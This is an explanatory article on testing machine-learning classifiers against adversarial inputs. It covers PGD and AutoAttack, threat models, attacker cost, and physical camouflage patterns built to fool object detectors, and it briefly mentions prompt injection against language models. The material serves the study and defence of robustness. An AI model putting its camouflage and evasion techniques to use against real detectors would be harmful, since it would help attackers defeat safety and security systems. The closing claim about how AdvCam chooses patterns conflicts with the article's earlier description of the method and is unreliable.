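# Testing machine-learning systems against disguised and adaptive attacks

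## Adversarial inputs and how robustness to them is measured

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning system err. For example, an attacker can slightly alter the colour values of a cat photograph that a classifier labels correctly, using a pattern computed from the classifier itself. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier will often label it as a dog. Spam filters face an older version of the problem. Many score a message by its words, some of which count towards spam and some against it. A spammer can misspell the incriminating words or add innocent ones until the score drops below the filter's threshold, and the recipient still gets the advertisement. Both systems may do very well on ordinary test data, which rarely contains such inputs, so accuracy on that data gives little indication of how a system will fare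 against an attacker.

The first cases came from spam filtering. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning filter could be used to find words that would get a message past another. In the same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted that inserted "good words" could defeat linear filters. In 2012 and 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues attacked non-linear models, which many researchers had hoped would hold up better, by following their gradients (the derivatives that show how the output responds to each part of the input). In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that deep image networks had the same weakness. Dozens of defences followed, and stronger attacks broke most of them. One that has lasted is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial inputs generated afresh during training. *Towards Deep Learning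 Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave it its usual form. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that a number of other defences had only made gradients useless to the attacker.

### A pixel budget and a gradient

Most published tests use images and limit the attacker with a single number, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which is the largest change to an input that the test allows. Under the most common rule, the attacker may change every colour value in the image, but none by more than $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

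A rule of this kind limits a norm, a measure of the overall size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $\ell_0$ norm is the number of values changed. The usual $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers set these thresholds so that the true label should stay the same for any image within the budget.

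To find a harmful change, the attacker needs a direction. Training a model means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the model gives little credence to the true label $y$ of input $x$. The attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient-based attack, does this in small steps:

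$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

At each step the attack computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every colour value and moves each value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls back any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value.

A linear classifier computes the score $s = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$ from the brightness of an image's two pixels and answers "cat" when $s$ is positive. An image of a cat has brightness (0.6, 0.5), so its score is 0.2 and the classifier is right. With the usual logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$, the loss is 0.598. The attacker has a budget of 0.1 per pixel and a step of 0.06. To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score, so it darkens the first pixel, which has a positive weight, and brightens the second,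 which has a negative one. The first step leads to (0.54, 0.56), which is within the budget. The score falls to 0.02 and the loss rises to 0.683, but the answer is still "cat". The second step would lead to (0.48, 0.62), a change of 0.12 in each pixel, so the projection cuts the change back to 0.1. The final image is (0.5, 0.6), with a score of −0.1 and a loss of 0.744, and the classifier gets it wrong.

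For a linear classifier, one can verify that no better attack exists. The budget lets the attacker lower the score by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so this attacker can overturn any score below 0.3 but none above it. The same sum helps explain why invisible changes do so much damage. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the small changes to them all push the score in the same direction.

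No such check is possible for neural networks, because the gradient changes from one point to the next, and a more thorough search tends to find more adversarial examples. The older fast gradient sign method uses the whole budget in one step. Against a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to be robust, this left 56.1% of test images correctly classified, while seven steps of PGD left 50.0% and twenty steps left 45.8%. The result also depends on the starting point, which PGD usually picks at random within the budget. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. The losses that PGD reached from 100,000 random starts nevertheless clustered tightly, and Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would find much better solutions. *Adversarial Robustness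 of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system still classifies correctly under attack. Croce and colleagues define it strictly, as the share for which no change within the attacker's budget causes an error. Computing that figure exactly is generally intractable, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run a particular attack and report the share of inputs for which it found no error. This can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it, because an attack such as PGD may miss an adversarial input that exists within the budget. Certification methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is often far below the true value.

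Attack success rate describes the same events from the attacker's side, and a reader needs to know its unit. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, define it for an attack $a$ on a test set $D$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_a(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbb{I}(d_x \le \epsilon)$$

where $d_x$ is the size of the change with which the attack fooled the model on input $x$, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is then exactly one minus the attack success rate. It follows that an image which the model gets wrong before anyone has touched it counts as a successful attack with a change of zero.

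The attack success rate can also be calculated over only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 540 after it. Its robust accuracy is 54%. The attack success rate is 46% under the definition above, but 40% (360 of 900) if only the initially correct images count. If the attacker tries each image several times, the success rate per attempt would differ again.

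### What the attacker sees

PGD uses the model's derivatives, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. An attack with this access is called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and learns about the model by sending it inputs, each of which is called a query. For example, a spammer might email drafts to his own account to see which ones reach the inbox. An attacker who cannot query the target may still try a transfer attack, which means building an adversarial input on one model and using it against another.

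Attacks are more effective when the attacker has access to the target network, as experiments by Mądry and colleagues show. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Seven-step PGD run on the network itself cut this to 50.0%. When they ran the same attack on an independently trained copy and tested the original network on the resulting images, accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had received only ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%. A tester who had tried only this last attack would have concluded that the network was nearly immune.

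Tests also differ in whether the attack takes account of the defence. A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks, such as last year's spam, made before the defence under test and not changed in response to it. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. The spammer with the test account is carrying out a crude adaptive attack, and a filter that stops every message in last year's collection may still let through the fifteenth draft of his message.

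### AutoAttack

Researchers who proposed a defence used to test it with PGD, or something weaker, at settings they chose themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons why such tests could greatly overstate a model's robustness. First, a fixed step size suits some models but not others, and an attack with the wrong step size stalls early. Second, when a model assigns its predicted class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions.

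AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so users don't have to tune them. The first is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and, when progress stalls, halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The second runs Auto-PGD against nine wrong classes in turn, using a different loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

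The mixture matters because each attack can miss adversarial examples that another finds. One CIFAR-10 model in the study kept 79.67% accuracy under the first attack and 41.16% under the second. Another kept 79.28% under FAB, the same as its accuracy with no attack, and 20.44% under Square Attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% against a reported 47.04%, so their conjecture about PGD was not far wrong for their own model, though it was badly wrong for some others.

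AutoAttack became the standard image test because of these results, its modest computing needs and its lack of settings to tune. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, adopted AutoAttack, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. Croce and Hein proposed it only as the minimal test for a new defence.

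A good attack can fail because it is poorly implemented. AttackBench, a benchmark for the attacks themselves, covers 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. It allows each the same number of passes through the model, counting both forward passes and the backward passes that yield gradients. For each image, it records the smallest successful change that any attack found. These records give the curve that a hypothetical best attack would produce, showing robust accuracy at each size of change allowed. An attack's optimality score measures how closely its own curve matches that one, with 100% for a perfect match. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of the project by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, reports that Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. A defence tested with the second library would have looked considerably stronger only because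 that implementation of the attack was weaker.

### Where the image benchmarks stand

An ordinary network has no robustness on this measure. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model with standard training that scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.00% under AutoAttack at the 8/255 budget. The best defended model on the leaderboard in late 2020 reached 65.87% under the same attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. In the table, clean accuracy means accuracy on unaltered images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

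| Test and budget | Robust accuracy of the leading model | Clean accuracy of the same model | Average loss of clean accuracy, all listed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.52 points |

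The last column is approximate because Bunzel had to use a related architecture as the point of comparison for about half of the models. The first column clearly shows that, after a decade of work, an attacker limited to barely visible changes still defeats the leading model on about one in four CIFAR-10 images and well over a third of ImageNet images. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, but we can't tell from the figures whether progress has stopped since then or researchers have just stopped submitting models.

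### Where real attacks differ

Even a perfect score in this table would leave two gaps. One is that real attackers have no reason to stay within the budget, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes of this kind necessary but not sufficient. Researchers at the security firm McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign, and a Tesla with an earlier Mobileye camera system drove 50 miles per hour over the limit. The tape changes a few pixels by more than any customary $\ell_\infty$ budget allows, but it looks like ordinary tape. An attack whose changes pass for something ordinary in this way is a camouflage attack. The spammer's misspellings are another example. A pixel budget doesn't apply to them, but his customers must still be able to read the message. Changes with a small norm are only one of several kinds that a test can permit.

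The other gap is that real attackers adapt to the defence, which AutoAttack does only partly. It computes new adversarial inputs for every model, but its procedure never varies, so a defender can study it in advance. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which uses AutoAttack in its own experiments, traces the method's popularity to a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. The checklist included diverse attacks, evidence that the attacks had converged, and adaptive attacks. AutoAttack covers the first two items, but whoever runs the test has to supply the adaptive attacks.

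The maintainers of RobustBench exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem each time they answer, because such defences often obstruct gradient-based attacks without removing the adversarial inputs (gradient masking). They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks on the listed models, though they acknowledge on the RobustBench website that such evaluations are very time-consuming and hard to standardise. An organisation that already uses one of the excluded defences cannot rely on the leaderboard and needs its own adaptive test. Even that test would not guarantee robustness. Florian Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that new adaptive attacks broke many defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

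## Specifying the attacker: goals, knowledge, permitted changes and cost

A threat model describes the attacker that an adaptive test should imitate, including the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. A robust accuracy of 60% means little without a threat model, because a system may resist a stranger who gets ten attempts but fail badly against a former employee who kept a copy of the model.

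To be useful for testing, a threat model must be specific enough that two testers who read it would agree on whether its rules allowed a given attempt and whether the attempt succeeded. For example, a threat model for a spam filter could say that "a person with no access to the model, sending at most 100 messages from new accounts over a week, should get no more than two advertisements into the inbox". "The filter should resist sophisticated spammers" is too vague, because it defines neither the permitted attempts nor success. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add that the rules should be set so that no practical attack or defence always wins.

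A taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps a tester notice what a threat model has left out. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals include stopping the system from working, making it produce wrong outputs and extracting private information. For generative systems such as chatbots, the taxonomy adds misuse as a fourth goal. It lists prompt injection, which can take the form of hidden instructions in material that a language model reads, under all four. The five headings don't include the cost of an attack or the order of moves, so a tester has to add both.

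### Goal and knowledge

A description of the attacker's goal should state what the attacker gains and what counts as success. Researchers usually define success as an error by the model. An attack is targeted if it must cause a particular error and untargeted if any error will do. A thief who must be misidentified as the owner to unlock a stolen phone needs a targeted attack, but a banned visitor who only wants to get past a camera unrecognized can use an untargeted one.

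A real attacker may succeed without any such error. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, cite an experiment by Nassi and colleagues in which "phantom" figures with no depth made real cars stop. The cars' software behaved as intended, because its developers had tuned it to prioritise human silhouettes. Conversely, a model's error may be worthless to an attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. It classes some as attacks that would not have achieved a real attacker's goals and others as attacks that academics staged without malice.

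The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to describe what an attacker knows, and Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers use them inconsistently. For example, when an attacker knows almost everything about the model except its training data, Hui and colleagues call the setting gray-box, while Shan and colleagues call much the same setting white-box. A clearer threat model lists the parts of the system (training data, input features, model design, weights, any processing before or after the model) and states whether the attacker has perfect, limited or no knowledge of each. The list has to cover the whole system, because an attacker who has the weights but doesn't know how the system resizes images before passing them to the model may compute a change that the resizing removes.

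### Query access

Most published black-box attacks assume a classifier that answers every query immediately. Facebook's spam defence, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, gives an attacker much less. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link has to get past four layers:

- The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, so it blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time.
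- The access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
- The activity layer compares the account's behaviour with that of ordinary users, including how fast it acts.
- The application layer examines the content itself. The deep networks that researchers usually attack do their work here.

A spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, show a CAPTCHA or wait before acting, and it may treat the same post differently another time. This description is based on the company's own experience and explains the design, but doesn't measure how many spammers get through. Still, it suggests that an attack such as Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries per image, would be hard to carry out from ordinary user accounts.

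A threat model should state how many queries the attacker may send, over what period, what the system returns (a score, a label or nothing), and what the attacker loses with each failed attempt. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about the access outsiders have to their systems. Only 4.1% reported the access that a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported enough for a black-box attack. The table compares the number of queries that outsiders may send with the smallest number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

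| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | about 16% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on attacks that use a moderate number of queries, which real systems seldom allow. The mismatch is smaller than that suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher, as it is for about 24% of the sample. But just over half of the practitioners allow outsiders fewer than 100 queries or none at all. An attacker facing those limits has to guess well or build the attack on another model.

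These figures cover permitted access and leave out stolen model files and dishonest employees. They also don't measure how often an attack would succeed. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts, so the percentages are only a rough guide to industry as a whole.

### Five kinds of permitted change

The rules must also specify what the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five possibilities, which differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in what the result must preserve.

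| Permitted change | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, altered so that a person cannot tell it from the original | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks or sounds genuine to a person | A voicemail that makes a home voice assistant unlock a door |
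| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content or performs a certain function | Spam that delivers an advertisement; malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone |

An attack can be much harder when it must preserve a particular message than when any message of the same kind will do. A spammer who must deliver one specific advertisement can only disguise it, but one who can use any advertisement can write hundreds and send whichever gets through. A test that alters messages from a collection of old spam measures only the harder task.

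Most of these rules depend on human judgement, and the people judging can have different relationships to the attacker. A security guard at an entrance is looking for disguises. Viewers of a pirated match want the pirate to succeed and will forgive a poor picture. When someone posts an intimate image to harass the person in it, other users are bystanders, and the image need only be recognisable to them. A threat model should specify whose judgement counts and what that person has to accept. Testers use human participants to find out whether a particular disguise meets that condition.

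The attacker also faces practical limits on his tools. A banned visitor may be free to look like anyone, but he still has to build the disguise from make-up or prosthetics, and it has to work under the camera's lighting.

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used a different rule, in which the attacker receives a random input from the test data and may only make changes with a small norm. Of the five kinds, this is closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, the only one for which they couldn't find a compelling real case. In many situations an attacker benefits from a less noticeable change but can still use a more noticeable one if that fails. Some malware defences assume that the attacker can alter only a limited number of features in a malicious program. Gilmer and colleagues consider this implausible, since malware authors can rewrite their code in countless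 ways and still have it work.

### Money, labour and the order of moves

Papers on black-box attacks usually measure cost in queries. A 2021 contest showed that this can be misleading. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing web pages so that each page looked the same but each of seven detectors gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. If teams tied, the one that had used fewer queries won. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the organisers' records for the four teams that achieved a perfect score.

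| Place | Queries | What the records and the teams' accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people; last submission on day 42, the final day |
| 2 | 343 | Held the lead at an earlier stage |
| 3 | 608 | One person; finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Automated, probably with little human effort |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries but may have taken the most working time. They had first planned to copy the detectors' behaviour with a black-box method that needed many queries, but changed their minds when they saw how few the leader had used. According to slides that Apruzzese and colleagues presented in 2023, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field. The figure of 42 days overstates the winners' working time, because they deliberately waited to see how other teams did. Even so, a phisher with no reason to save queries would probably prefer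 the third-place or fourth-place method.

Researchers rarely count this labour. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 27% of the papers did not mention economics. In their slides, they report that only three papers gave a cost in money and none measured human effort. The choice of targets was also narrow, with 63% of the papers using image data and only 20% testing a real machine-learning system. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers who pay for their attacks are easiest to find.

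A threat model should also compare the attack with easier ways to reach the same goal. Several papers motivate their work with stop signs subtly altered to mislead self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which needs no expertise and works in any light. A better sign classifier does not help when the sign is missing or covered, but a car that handles missing signs safely also has some protection against the subtle attack.

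Apruzzese and colleagues propose that defenders first estimate how probable an attack is from its likely benefit and cost to the attacker. Defenders then combine this probability with the damage the attack would do to estimate the risk, and compare that risk with the cost of a countermeasure.

The last field is the order of moves. If the attacker moves first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which a defender can learn to recognise. Testing on a static attack set gives the defender this advantage. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished defence and choose inputs that it handles badly. Several published detectors of adversarial inputs looked effective until Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked them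 this way. In spam filtering, the two sides respond to each other repeatedly, so the threat model must also state how quickly each can do so.

### A pirated boxing match, field by field

Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid for it. The platform runs software that compares each stream with the official broadcast and shuts down copies. In the table, the goal, starting input and permitted changes follow their account. The other entries are invented, and a real tester would replace them with facts about the platform.

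| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the stream running until the match ends; any failure to recognise it will do |
| Starting input | The official broadcast, which the pirate cannot choose |
| Permitted changes | Any that still let viewers enjoy the match |
| Knowledge | Knows that software compares streams with the broadcast; knows nothing of the model's design or weights |
| Query access | 20 trial streams of older matches; learns only whether and when the platform stops each one |
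| Money and labour | One person, two days, $200 |
| Order of moves | The platform installs its software, then the pirate experiments; neither changes method during the match |

A tester can carry this out by giving a competent video editor the accounts, the two days and the money, then counting how many streams of new matches last to the end. Viewers would have to confirm that the surviving streams are still worth watching.

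A small pixel budget is a poor model of this pirate. Real pirates crop the picture, add a large border or re-film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Even shifting the picture sideways by one pixel, which viewers would never notice, exceeds the usual budget of 8/255. Where a white glove meets a black background, the shift turns a black pixel white, a change of 255/255, or about 32 times the budget.

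Raising the budget doesn't solve the problem, because an $\ell_\infty$ budget that permitted that shift would have to be 1, the whole range from black to white, and would also permit replacing the match with a blank screen. The norm measures how far pixel values have moved, while the pirate's customers care about whether they can see the punches. The budget also allows the pirate to make thousands of tiny changes in exactly the right directions, but finding those directions takes gradients or a great many queries, and he has neither. The platform therefore couldn't conclude from a high robust accuracy at 8/255 that cropping would fail, or from a low one that this pirate could get through.

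The cost field also helps predict which method the pirate will choose. An attack that costs $C$ and earns $B$ with probability $p$ has an expected profit of $pB - C$. Suppose a successful stream earns $2,000. Cropping costs $50 in labour each time and works 60% of the time, for an expected profit of $1,150. Building a copy of the platform's model and computing an attack on it costs $3,000 and works 95% of the time, for an expected loss of $1,100 on a single stream, so a pirate who plans only one stream will crop.

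If the copied model stays useful for ten matches, however, the expensive method brings in $16,000, against $11,500 for cropping. It becomes the better choice from the fifth match onwards. The argument that attackers prefer cheap methods is therefore weaker where they can reuse an expensive one or sell it. In a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, said that the expensive part of an adversarial attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, not the optimisation. Once such a tool exists, each further attack costs little.

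### What attackers have been seen to do

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for gradient-based attacks outside the laboratory and found little evidence of them. In August 2022, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers to check logos, login forms and overall page appearance. During July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most frequently targeted websites and referred them to human analysts.

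Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages and stopped when they had found 100 that might be adversarial inputs. The others were merely unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo. In the 100 pages they found the following tricks, sometimes several on one page:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
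| Cropping | 20 |
| Company name left out | 16 |
| Logo left out | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images, and none of the tricks requires computing a gradient. But nobody can reliably tell from a finished page whether its maker guessed which changes would work or computed them. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that only the attacker could confirm which it was, and their paper ends with "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet".

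Another reason for caution is that the sample contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A gradient-based attack can keep changing a page until the detector is confidently wrong, and the analysts would never have seen a page that the detector confidently passed as harmless. The study is therefore weak evidence about how rare sophisticated attacks are, though it is good evidence that simple tricks cause trouble for a commercial detector.

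*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concludes that attacks on machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents, though practitioners can report only the attacks they have noticed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns software that watches network traffic for intruders. Outsiders can't see the gradients of such a system, and it isn't designed to accept queries from them. The paper repeats an earlier observation that there is no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to evade one, and it considers simple blind changes to the traffic the most practical attack.

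Attackers may be able to do similar damage without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows much the same steps as a gradient-based attack but tries random changes and keeps the best. If this search works well enough, evidence that criminals don't compute gradients is little reason to think a system is safe from them.

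Other attackers rely on a trusted sender to get past the filter. Guardio's *AccountDumpling*, a security company's investigation of one phishing operation, estimates that it had roughly 30,000 victims. Owners of Facebook business accounts received an email, sent through Google, warning that Facebook would disable their account. A filter that relies heavily on the sender's reputation has little reason to block such a message, however well it analyzes the text. Guardio also found that the operators supervised their attacks live and kept changing their methods. Guardio sells protection against such attacks, and a single case can't show how common they are, but this one does show that an inexpensive attack can also be adaptive.

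### The likely attacker or the informed one

Given this evidence, a company with a limited budget might reasonably test only against cheap, common attacks. However, Kerckhoffs's principle, applied to machine learning, requires a tester to assume that the attacker knows the defence. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to stay secret. Attackers can learn how a defence works from former employees, leaked files or their own failed attempts, so a defence that depends on secrecy may fail without warning.

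The comparison with ciphers is imperfect. The owner of a cipher can quickly restore its security by changing the key. A classifier's closest equivalent to a key is its trained weights, and keeping them secret protects it only partly. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues described in the previous section, an attacker who had only an independently trained copy of the network still did about 60% as much damage as one who had the network's own weights.

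Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, but argue that defences against less informed attackers also deserve study, because such attackers are more common and companies have to set priorities. The disagreement over which attacker to assume is smaller than the title of their paper suggests, since tests against the two kinds of attacker support different conclusions.

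If a system fails against the likely attacker, its owner has an urgent problem, because many people can already carry out the attack. If it passes, the owner has learned only that today's common methods don't work well against it. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) ran 12 evasion attacks on detectors of phishing websites and found that the realistic ones, which require few resources, reduced performance by 3 to 10%. Against some detectors, the most realistic attacks had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.22). The paper calls these detectors immune, but the result means only that the experiment did not establish a drop in performance. It also doesn't show what a phisher could achieve after studying one of the detectors for a month.

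A failure against the informed attacker proves that a weakness exists, but whether anyone will exploit it depends on the cost of acquiring the knowledge and on what else the attacker could spend the money on. A pass is more valuable if the tester made a serious attempt, because a less informed attacker under the same rules should do no better, since the informed attacker can always ignore what he knows. Gilmer and colleagues use this reasoning to check published results. If a defence appears to resist a white-box attack better than a black-box attack, the white-box attack was probably faulty.

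This reasoning holds only if the other rules stay the same. A tester who gives the attacker the full weights but a budget of 8/255 has not tested against a pirate with a video editor, who knows far less but may change the video far more. A platform could pass that test and still miss every pirated boxing match. The tester should therefore base the permitted changes on the real attacker's goal, whatever level of knowledge they assume.

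With those changes fixed, a tester can increase the attacker's knowledge in steps. Barradas and colleagues did this for FlowLens, a system that identifies websites from network traffic, in work that Apruzzese and colleagues single out for praise. The first attackers didn't know that FlowLens existed, and they failed. Later attackers had more knowledge and greater capabilities. Such a series can show how much an attacker has to learn before a defence fails, and the defence's owner can then estimate the resources someone would need to learn it.

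## Testing with disguised objects and images

A test input can include only the changes that the threat model allows. An attacker who faces a camera usually can't edit the pixels, but he can repaint his car, print a shirt or put a sticker on a road sign. The pattern has to work after printing, at a distance and in poor light, which rules out the faint changes allowed by the usual pixel budget. It also has to look ordinary enough that nobody stops the attacker or peels it off. Gilmer and colleagues call this a non-suspicious input.

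### From surface to printed pattern

The attacker first chooses a surface to alter, such as a car's bodywork or the front of a shirt, and changes nothing else. The surface doesn't have to be part of the target object. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) made an image classifier mistake a revolver for toilet tissue by altering only the price tag next to the revolver.

The next step is to constrain the pattern so that it looks natural. AdvCam, the method that Duan and colleagues introduced, asks the attacker for a picture of the desired style, for example rust, snow or a stain. It then minimises a sum of four terms:

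$$L = L_{\text{style}} + L_{\text{content}} + L_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

The style term compares the colours and textures of the pattern with those of the style picture, using the internal features of an image network. The content term keeps the object recognisable to people, and the smoothness term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The last term is small when the classifier is wrong. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the attack but worsens the disguise. In tests on 2,000 images, raising $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the altered region from 40 to 120 pixels a side increased it by up to 40%.

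A pattern that works in one photograph may fail when the camera moves, so the attacker renders it under many views, distances and lights and optimises its average effect. This is expectation over transformation, a method that Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2017. For an attacker who wants to hide an object from a detector, it can be written as

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\big[\, s(A(x, \delta, t)) \,\big] + \lambda N(\delta)$$

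Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $x$ is a scene and $t$ is a transformation drawn at random from a range $T$, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. $A$ places the transformed pattern in the scene, $s$ is the detector's confidence that the object is there, and $N$ penalises an unnatural appearance. The attack cannot average over every possible view, so it draws a new random batch at each step and follows the average gradient. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula, with a smoothness penalty for $N$.

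A low average can hide a bad view. Suppose a detector reports a car whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5, and an attacker is choosing between two paint patterns:

| Pattern | Front | Side | Rear | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Expectation over transformation selects pattern A because it has the better average, although the detector still finds the car from behind. Pattern B hides the car from all three sides. AdvCam would select B because it optimises against the worst transformation instead of the average.

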